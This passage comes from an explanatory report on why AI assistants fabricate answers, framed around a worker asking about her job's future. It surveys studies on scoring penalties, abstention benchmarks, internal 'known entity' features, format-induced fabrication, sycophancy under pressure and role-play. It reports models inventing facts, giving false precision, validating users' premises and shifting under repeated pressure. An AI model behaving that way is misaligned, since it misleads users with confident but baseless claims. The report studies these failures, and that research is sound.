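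The penalty makes both layoff predictions score lower than abstaining, but it still favours "you will not", which tells Dana little. A stricter threshold would help in her case. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 and "you will not" scores −0.60, which is worse than abstaining.

The scheme also has no category for "about 16%", which is probably the most useful reply. Kalai and colleagues accept that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. The scheme also penalises both mistakes equally, although false reassurance could make Dana lose months in which she might have been looking for work. Kalai and colleagues considered matching penalties to real harm but judged it impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user.

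OpenAI's rules for its models don't set the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague. For example, in Dana's case, a penalty of only 0.1 points would fit the ranking, but "you will be laid off by June" would still score about +0.08, better than abstaining.

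### Telling models the cost of a mistake

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested these ideas on four models, again with SimpleQA. They first asked the questions with no mention of scoring. Then they added a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The shares below are calculated from the paper's published scores and are accurate to within one or two percentage points.

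| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed at least a third of each model's wrong answers, and about two-thirds for three of the models. It also removed some of every model's correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check would be less reliable for Dana, because a model that writes "April" both times passes even if April is wrong.

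When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, without any check. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They were still too confident about which of their answers were right.

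### Reasoning models and missing information

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason before answering made them worse at noticing when a question leaves out information they need, as Dana's does by not naming her company.

AbstentionBench reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled 20, some of them adapted, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises, questions of opinion, and questions about events after the model's training. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting the background information and leaving only the final question. They tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have. A small language model marked the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had also marked.

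Model size made almost no difference to how well models abstained, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models their developers had built them from. It was lower even in mathematics and science, the fields that reasoning training concentrates on. The reasoning models often made up the missing background and then solved the problem, much as an assistant might invent a budget review at Dana's employer.

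Letting one of these models reason for longer raised its accuracy, but it abstained no better or did worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of their final answers. An instruction listing the situations that call for abstention helped both kinds of model, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Learning from example answers and then from people's preferences generally improved abstention. The final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced it. This result supports Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading more directly, although it comes from a single family of models. Abstention on questions with missing background, however, dropped sharply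 in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues think the training examples may have included too few such questions.

If rewards can discourage abstention, different rewards should be able to encourage it. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) first compared reasoning models with people. They analysed replies from 83 volunteers who were asked to judge whether questions were answerable. People spotted unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models abstained less reliably, even though their instructions warned that information might be missing. They also tended to write at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, although they needed no more than about the first quarter of it to identify what was missing.

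The researchers therefore rewarded models for a correct final response and penalised any reasoning that continued after the model had determined whether something essential was missing. With this reward, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions. The models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so a model trained this way might learn to detect a missing number in an arithmetic problem but not a missing employer in a question about a layoff.

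### How often models fabricate

Fabrication rates depend heavily on the questions. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA". The models still made up an answer 33.6% of the time, with rates from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 identified 97.5% of the invented names as unknown but gave wrong answers to 44% of the SimpleQA questions.

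Newer models also differ widely. The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience factual test of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also got 57% of the questions right, so these rates can't be shares of all answers. They are probably shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, which would mean GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to about 37% of all questions. Stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures are more useful for showing how much models vary than for predicting what Dana's assistant would do in December.

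None of these tests includes questions about one employee's future. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) comes somewhat closer by testing 29 models on its author's biography, where the author can check every claim. Employees could test an assistant the same way, by asking about settled workplace facts they already know.

GPT-5's success in the test with invented microbes is probably too optimistic a guide to how it would answer Dana. Of the published tests, this one may seem the most like her case, since the models had no information about the species, but an unfamiliar Latin name is a clue that the model has nothing to draw on, and the researchers offered "NA" as a possible answer. Dana's question contains only familiar words and offers no such option.

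## What happens inside a model that answers without knowledge

Researchers have traced part of what happens inside a model when a question contains an unfamiliar name. Their work also suggests why a familiar name can lead a model to answer even when it lacks the requested fact.

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers call a pattern in these numbers a feature when it reliably accompanies a recognisable idea, such as basketball or first names. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million possible features, and used it to work out which features strengthen or weaken others. They then turned features up or down in the real model to see whether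 its replies changed as expected.

### A default of not answering

Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about anyone of that name, but the next word was likely to be a sport. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the assistant version which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

In the trace, sports features pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to any exchange between a user and an assistant activate this group, so Haiku seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppressed the group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

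Altering the features mostly supported this account:

| Person in the question | Change to the features | What Haiku did |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Turn up "known entity" and "known answer" | Named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | Turn down "known answer" | Sometimes replied with a word of doubt, such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Turn up "unfamiliar name" | Did not decline, contrary to expectation |

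The account seems incomplete, given the last result and the very large changes the researchers had to make to get interesting effects. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Haiku 3.5 is two years old, and newer models may work differently.

In the case most like Dana's, the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined when they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers turned them down far enough, Haiku declined that question too. So recognising the name was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't name a correct paper.

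### Similar features in other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found features of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones.

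Turning up the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline almost every question about unknown items, and even a question about where LeBron James was born. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model fabricate an answer. The model had declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but with the feature turned up, it described him as a baseball player born on 1 August 1994. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama.

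Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the version of Gemma 2 that had only been pretrained, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that recognition develops in pretraining and post-training then connects it to refusal.

That connection can be missing. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how well the activations of four Polish models separated famous names from invented ones. The models' AUROC scores were between 0.95 and 1.00, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them obscure or invented, the models declined twice and hedged once. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka altered a similar familiarity signal in the newer Gemma-4-12B, which does decline some questions. Its refusal rate ranged from 24% to 100% for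 well-known names and from 0% to 73% for unknown ones, depending on the direction and strength of the change.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, it responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that police had not released a patient's condition. Dana's situation is similar because her employer hasn't disclosed its plans. The feature predicted wrong answers imperfectly, with an AUROC of 0.73, and the researchers measured this only on questions the model answered.

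### Wrong answers that look like memory

Recognition can also make a wrong answer harder to detect. If a model's training text often mentions Barack Obama and Chicago together, the model may correctly say that he worked there or wrongly say that he was born there. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed, which let them separate such errors from errors with no strong link to the person.

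Errors that relied on an association produced activations much like those of correct recall. For a Llama 3 model, standard detectors separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. A model trained to decline did so in only 33% of the cases with a misleading association, compared with 82% of the cases without one.

These errors made up 14% of answers about the most-viewed group of subjects on Wikipedia and 1% of answers about the least-viewed group. But the model was also right far more often about the most-viewed group, 52% of the time compared with 5%. Answers about popular subjects are therefore more reliable on average, but their errors are harder to spot.

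How often a model fabricates also depends on the kind of fact. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small models about invented people, places and companies. Models fabricated more often when a simple mathematical rule could roughly convert the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer, as with a landmark and its country. Such a rule works less well for a company and its chief executive, but one model still named "Golan Vekstein" as head of the invented Dalete Systems. The correlation between fabrication and how well the rule worked ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the models. The study's 15 kinds of fact didn't include closure dates, so it's unclear where Dana's question would fall.

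### Neurons that predict fabrication

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of fabrication in individual neurons, the small calculating units that make up much of a model. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the words that contained the answer, then trained a classifier to tell wrong answers from right ones using as few neurons as possible. They called the neurons whose activity pointed towards a wrong answer "H-Neurons", for hallucination.

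The classifier used less than 0.1% of the neurons in each model. The researchers then tested it on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". For comparison, they trained other classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | H-Neurons as a share of all neurons | Accuracy with random neurons | Accuracy with H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
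| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.035% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.001% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

The method worked on invented medicines in five of the six models, although even random neurons did well in Mistral-7B. It failed in Llama-3.1-8B, where it did worse than random neurons. This exception is serious for anyone hoping to use such a detector on private workplace facts, because, of the study's tests, this one is the closest to a question with no available answer.

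Gao and colleagues next multiplied the H-Neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the activity rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it, and comply with harmful requests. The trend wasn't smooth in every model or test. The researchers conclude that the neurons reflect over-compliance, a general tendency to give users what they ask for even when that means saying something untrue. If so, an invented closure date and a reply that agrees with Dana's fears may have the same cause. The classifiers also worked on the models before post-training, which fits the argument that pretraining already leaves a model prone to fabrication.

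*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined these claims in two small Gemma models. Detection still worked, but how well depended on the type of question. For Gemma 3 4B, AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on general web questions. Silencing the neurons as a group had a small but statistically significant effect. Accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and to 48.2% when the researchers instead silenced random neurons in the same layers.

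Even if these neurons promote fabrication, the fall in accuracy may have occurred because Cavus and colleagues marked refusals as incorrect, so a model that guessed less would also have scored lower.

Cavus and colleagues did not find that these particular neurons are special. Of the 22 they identified in Gemma 3 4B, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the method had left out. When many neurons rise and fall together, a classifier built to use few of them keeps one more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data reproduced only part of the set, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question. The signal therefore seems real but spread across many interchangeable neurons. They did not test over-compliance, so that part of the original study still needs an independent check.

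### Noticing that a question has no answer

Kirichenko and colleagues saw reasoning models express doubt and then answer anyway, and later studies measured this gap between noticing a problem and abstaining. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five such models mathematics problems with missing or faulty information and told them to reply "I don't know" if necessary information was missing. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems. One model invented a $9.99 handling charge to finish a sum.

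Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked why the problem was unanswerable. In a large share of the cases where the model ultimately failed, it could explain why correctly. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' activations. By the end of the reasoning, most probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time. When the researchers used the probes to decide when to prompt a model to abstain, the weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, with almost no loss of accuracy on answerable problems.

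Training can also narrow the gap between noticing that information is missing and abstaining. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, rewarded a Qwen3 model for abstaining on problems with missing information. After this training, the model noted the missing information in its written reasoning in 78% of cases but abstained in only 64%. The researchers then trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before starting to solve it. These models abstained nearly every time they noticed that something was missing.

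Probe results can overstate how well a model's internal state distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that probes separated the two in one popular test with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 0.87, because the unanswerable ones often covered different subjects. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.78, compared with 0.59 for the words alone. The models' confidence in their own answers was little better than chance at identifying the false assumptions. So if Dana asks when her program will close, a fluent, confident reply is no evidence that it will.

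### If Dana names a famous employer

None of these researchers asked about a private workplace fact, so applying their results to Dana is an inference. Suppose she works for a famous company and includes its name in her question. The name may activate "known entity" features and weaken the model's tendency to decline to answer, as Karpathy's name did, even though the model has no information about her program. The assistant might then give a month and a reason that fit what it has learned about the company.

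One experiment on newer models gives this some support. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models short notes about people with famous names, such as one saying that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. The models had to label the person's occupation from the note alone, so the correct label was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17% of the time, but never for invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did so. Nearly all of Luna's unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, whereas no model has memorized a closure date for Dana's program. The experiment therefore shows that a famous name can make one current model less likely to abstain, but not that it causes fabrication.

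*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), however, describes a test in which models chose between two scientists and made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous. It attributes the errors to specific associations, such as a link between a person and an institution. By that reasoning, a model may be more likely to invent a closure at an employer known for layoffs than at one that is merely famous.

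Researchers could test this inference by adapting Wang and Song's method of changing only the name. They would ask Dana's question many times in fresh chats, with search and memory switched off, naming a famous employer known for layoffs, an equally famous one without that reputation, an invented company or no company. They would count replies that give an unsupported month or reason for closing the program, but not true statements about the company's past. If the famous names produced no more of these fabrications than the invented one, the inference would be wrong. If they produced more, researchers could repeat the test on an open model, turn down its "known entity" features and see whether it invented months less often.

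## How the wording and format of a request produce invented answers

In Wang and Song's experiment, a famous name was enough to make one current model fill in a label it had no grounds for. The format of the reply can make a much bigger difference. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models questions that their inputs could not answer and changed only the required reply format.

Most of the inputs were invented social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Usman counted any definite description as a fabrication because the input didn't include anyone's reaction.

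### One question in three formats

In one version, the models answered in two to four sentences of prose. In another, they filled in a form in JSON, a format with named fields that software can read, and they could leave any field blank or enter "insufficient evidence". The strictest version removed those options and required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

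| Model | Fabricated in prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 fabricated a reaction in one of 40 prose replies and in all 40 forms with required fields. It had the same information each time, so the format must account for the difference. Usman attributes this to developers training models to treat a format as a strict rule and declining to answer as a mild preference. That fits the over-compliance Gao and colleagues described, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

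For most of the other models, the format matters less than Usman's main findings suggest. Sonnet and the open models, which anyone can download, already fabricated in most of their prose replies, so a form could not raise their rate much. The "insufficient evidence" option worked reliably only for GPT-5.5 and Opus, which already rarely fabricated in prose.

Haiku scored zero on the strictest form because it refused all 40 times to fill it in and explained why in prose. Opus refused 39 of 53 times. These replies are honest, but software that expects a completed form would treat them as errors, which is a problem for employers whose HR forms have required fields.

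Usman checked whether the weaker models had overlooked the option or couldn't produce it, using five open models and software that blocks any output that doesn't fit the form. In about 200 trials, the models never chose "insufficient evidence" or a blank for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. They did so 12 times for a less important field, the level of controversy, after they had already invented the rest.

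Telling a model not to make things up may not help either if the format has required fields. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models Usman tried, including GPT-5.5, though it completely stopped Phi-4 from fabricating. This part of the experiment had only ten trials per model.

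### The customer whose call nobody transcribed

Usman repeated the test with 20 customer support tickets. Each ticket gave details such as call length, priority and the number of earlier contacts, but said nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 again invented answers in every form with required fields but in none of its prose replies.

Most of the fabrications were in the sentiment field. GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment in all 20 forms, from a fixed list that left no room for a disclaimer. It invented complaints in three forms. It never invented a quote, because it could write "no quote available" on the blank line.

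In one case, GPT-5.5 labelled a customer "frustrated" on a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. Usman counts this as a fabrication, which is a little harsh, since someone who has already called three times is probably more likely to be frustrated. Like the hiring freeze at Dana's company, the earlier calls should raise an estimate, but the form had no place for one, so GPT-5.5 reported the frustration as a fact.

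None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the customers in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused to fill in the required form every time, and Opus returned a short form of its own with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Sonnet had fabricated reactions to 90% of the social media posts under the same conditions, so whether a model fabricates answers on one subject is a poor guide to whether it will on another. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were not just general caution.

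The samples were small, at 20 to 53 trials, but the gap for GPT-5.5 is far too large to be chance. Even allowing for sampling error, its fabrication rate was at most 13% in prose and at least 91% with required fields. The more serious limit is that Usman built the inputs so that no honest answer would fit the strictest form, so the results show what can happen in a bad case but not how often it happens in ordinary use. None of the questions asked for a forecast or concerned anyone's job.

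A completed form is weak evidence that its answers are accurate, even when the correct answers are available to the model. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best model got only 83% of the values right when working from text.

### Leaving room for "unknown"

If Dana writes, "Give me a month, a probability and the reason," her request is in effect a form with three required fields. It is looser than Usman's form because the assistant can always add a sentence of its own, and nobody has tested whether a request like this has the same effect. But its fields differ in the same way as the fields in Usman's form. The month is like the fixed list of sentiments, with twelve options and no "unknown". The reason could hold a disclaimer. Only the probability has an honest value, because the assistant can give a base rate without knowing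 anything about her company.

She could ask this instead:

> Will my program close by the end of June? Answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", using only what I've told you and what you can look up, and say which fact you relied on. If it's "unknown", give me a rough probability and name the group it comes from. Don't give a month or a reason for the closing unless one of those facts supports it. Then tell me who or what could settle the question.

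The order of the request follows a prompt in *I-CALM* (2026), which instructs a model to first say "I don't know" if that is true, and only then give its best guess and a confidence between 0 and 1. The main version of the prompt also states that a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4. Like the penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed, this scoring sets a threshold, because answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%. Dana could add a similar rule to her request, but overconfident models would still answer too often.

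Permission to abstain can have a large effect. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 100 questions without the supporting material. None abstained on any question without an instruction to do so. With one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. However, abstaining was always the right response, so a model that refuses every question, answerable or not, would have got full marks.

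Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested the opposite risk, that the format of a question leads a model to withhold an answer it could give. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third choice. "Unknown" was never correct, but the models chose it 35% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" had a similar effect. The extra choice made little difference on ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions.

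If Dana's request allows "unknown" as an answer and asks for nothing else, the assistant may answer "unknown" even when it could have told her something. The rewritten request therefore also asks for a probability and a next step. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that some models declined about half of its questions, and it similarly recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model also explains where to find reliable information.

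### A premise built into the question

People often word a request as if what they fear were already true. If Dana writes, "My boss is pushing me out. When will it happen?", she is asking only for a date, and any reply that names one accepts her first sentence as true. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts such a reply as sycophantic if it sacrifices accuracy by treating the premise as true, even if it never says "you're right".

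Such cases are hard to measure because most tests of sycophancy check whether a model agrees with a statement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) points out that people seeking personal advice tend to ask open questions instead. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that models struggle to spot and reject false premises. In one study of health questions, models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. "Could my boss be pushing me out?" should therefore be safer to ask than "When will my boss push me out?", although that study didn't involve workplaces.

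Dana's premise may be true, but neither she nor the assistant can check it. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues studied situations like this by writing 24 short prompts about ambiguous behaviour, six of them about workplace hierarchies. In one, a supervisor had been "unusually cold" in two meetings although nothing explicit had happened. They put each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025.

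Only 9 of the 72 replies left the situation open, meaning that they admitted the matter was unresolved, did not settle on one explanation and gave no advice that assumed one. All 18 replies about workplaces failed because their advice assumed an explanation. Only three of those 18 developed the user's own suspicion about a boss into a fuller story.

Half the prompts were in the first person and half described someone else's situation. The replies adopted the suggested interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person cases. Dana might get a more detached answer by writing about "an employee" instead of herself, but a gap that small could easily be chance. Also, one researcher coded all the replies, and the models are now old.

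Evidence from real conversations covers far more people, but in less detail. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for replies that could distort a user's picture of reality. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations contained a severe case. Among moderate and severe cases, the most common mechanism was validating what the user already believed, followed by "false precision", or specific answers to questions that nobody could answer. The most common subject was another person's thoughts or feelings, though claims about the future were also frequent.

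Sharma and colleagues list fabrication separately from false precision and found it less often. Their fabrication category is narrower than the one used here. They would count an exact closure date for Dana's program as false precision, while this report counts it as fabrication. They also found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a user's approval doesn't show that the answer had any basis.

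A reply that accepts one side of a story can also affect what the user does next. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After a sycophantic reply, Dana might avoid her boss, who may be able to tell her about the program.

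### Asking again and again

If the first answer is "I can't tell", a worried person will probably press for more. This is reasonable when she adds information that should change the answer, such as the grant agreement. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, makes a similar distinction in one of its rules, which marks a model down for reversing toward the user's position when the user presses without giving new reasons.

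In its sample of about 38,000 guidance conversations, Anthropic found sycophantic replies in 18% of those where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Pushing back may not have caused the difference, since people may argue more about the subjects on which Claude is most sycophantic. Relationship conversations, for instance, had both more pushback than average and a sycophancy rate of 25%. Anthropic later trained Claude Opus 4.7 on examples of this kind of pressure, and its sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6.

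In a more controlled test, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (*Reading Too Much Into It?*, 2026) gave eight models 604 short accounts of ambiguous behaviour and asked them to list possible explanations. In three follow-up messages, the user asked again for an explanation, seeming more unsettled each time, and in the last said they needed "a clear answer". None of the follow-ups added facts about the event.

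Between the first and last follow-ups, the share of explanations that models stated with high certainty rose from 1.9% to 4.9%. But the share they offered only as possibilities also rose, from 54% to 61%, while explanations they called likely became less common. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Nemotron-3-Super, accounted for most of the rise in high certainty. When Fong and colleagues sent the final request without the earlier conversation, the replies were less certain than those at the end of the dialogue.

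Pressing an assistant for an explanation tended to produce a comforting one. At the end of the dialogue, 37% of explanations suggested that the other person thought well of the user, and 7% suggested the opposite. If Dana pressed an assistant about her silent boss, it might tell her that he is probably just busy. That explanation could be as baseless as the April closure, and could do more harm if it persuades her to stop looking for other work.

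In at least one experiment, some models declined to judge a claim more often when the user insisted on it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave four models evidence that neither supported nor contradicted a claim. When the user insisted, abstention rose by 41 percentage points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen3.5. It barely changed in Gemma, and Nemotron almost never abstained in any version of the test. The wording of the request may explain the increase, because the user was asking for confirmation and the scoring counted "I can't confirm that" as abstention.

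In the same experiment, abstention fell by 32 points in Gemma and 7 in gpt-oss when the conversation already contained a confident statement of the claim from the assistant. If an assistant has told Dana "April", she may do better to start a new chat than to argue with it, because the earlier answer remains in the model's input for the rest of the conversation.

### Asking the assistant to play the manager

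Users can also get around "I can't tell" by asking for role-play, as in "Pretend you're my manager and tell me honestly whether you plan to keep me." No published experiment appears to have tested a model playing a user's own boss, but studies of imitation in general suggest that the answer would contain little information about the real person.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had them imitate that person. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the models' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with the people's own answers. Their accuracy was 0.748, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers scored 0.629. Models given only basic facts such as age, education and income scored 0.746. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models' estimates of a person's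 personality were often close to the population average.

Dana can give the assistant only a few anecdotes about her manager, far less than 500 answers. The assistant would mostly be playing a typical manager, whose plans are irrelevant to whether Dana's own manager wants to keep her.

The first-person voice also encourages detail. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, checked 366 diary-style entries that ChatGPT models had written in Renze's voice. The models had a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day. Records of Renze's life confirmed the scene in only 12 entries and contradicted it in 19. The largest group, 227 entries, placed real people, employers or locations in scenes that the models seemed to have invented. This is one person's case, and an AI model did most of the checking. Some unconfirmed scenes may have happened without leaving a record. Still,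 Dana should expect this pattern from an AI playing her manager, which might mention her real program and funder while describing a budget meeting that never took place.

A model can play a part with little change in how it represents the facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) instructed two open models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The models asserted beliefs from the figures' time that are now known to be false, but measurements of their activations showed little change in how they represented the truth of those statements. So if an assistant playing your employer says "I decided in November to let you go", it would be producing a line that suits the character, not revealing a view it had been holding back.

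Developers may hold what an assistant says in role-play to a different standard from its ordinary answers. According to thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic treats playing a character as a "performative assertion", separate from lying. Role-play is a sensible way for an employee to rehearse a difficult conversation with a manager, as long as the employee doesn't treat the replies as a forecast.

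### What an honest guess looks like

Dana could also write, "I know you can't be sure. Just guess." No published experiment seems to have tested those words on a question about someone's job. There is a good argument that the assistant should do as she asks, since she has said she knows the answer will be uncertain. She may have to decide this month whether to apply for other jobs, and if the assistant refuses, she has to guess alone, probably with a worse idea of the base rate.

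Guesses can also contain real information. When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had previously skipped, compared with 50% by chance. But the answers to those problems followed from the text the models were given. Nothing in Dana's message favors one month over another, so forcing the assistant to choose can't produce an informed guess.

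Researchers disagree about how to classify a hedged guess. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) treats "Most likely red" as a failure to abstain, and would presumably do the same with "Probably April, but I can't be certain." The April reply might count as abstaining under the broader definition that Kirichenko and colleagues use. Neither definition depends on whether the speaker had any reason to say April, which is what matters to Dana.

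A guess is honest if the assistant states its basis and claims no more than that basis supports. Two examples are "About 6%, which is the rate for US employees in general" and "June, if I have to pick a month, because you said the grant ends then." Even "April" can be honest if the assistant adds that it picked the month arbitrarily because the user asked for one. The answer becomes a fabrication if the assistant presents April as a finding or supports it with a spring budget review that nobody mentioned.

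Dana can check the guess by asking the assistant what it is based on. The assistant may invent that too, so its answer helps only if it includes something she told it or something she can look up.

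## What memory and access to company files change

So far Dana's assistant has had little beyond the message she typed. Memory adds details from her earlier chats, but seldom a private workplace fact, because most of those details came from Dana herself. A connected assistant can also search company files, which may contain the list she is worried about. Neither memory nor file access makes the answer safe to rely on, because a model can add guesses to remembered details and misread files.

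### What models add to three known facts

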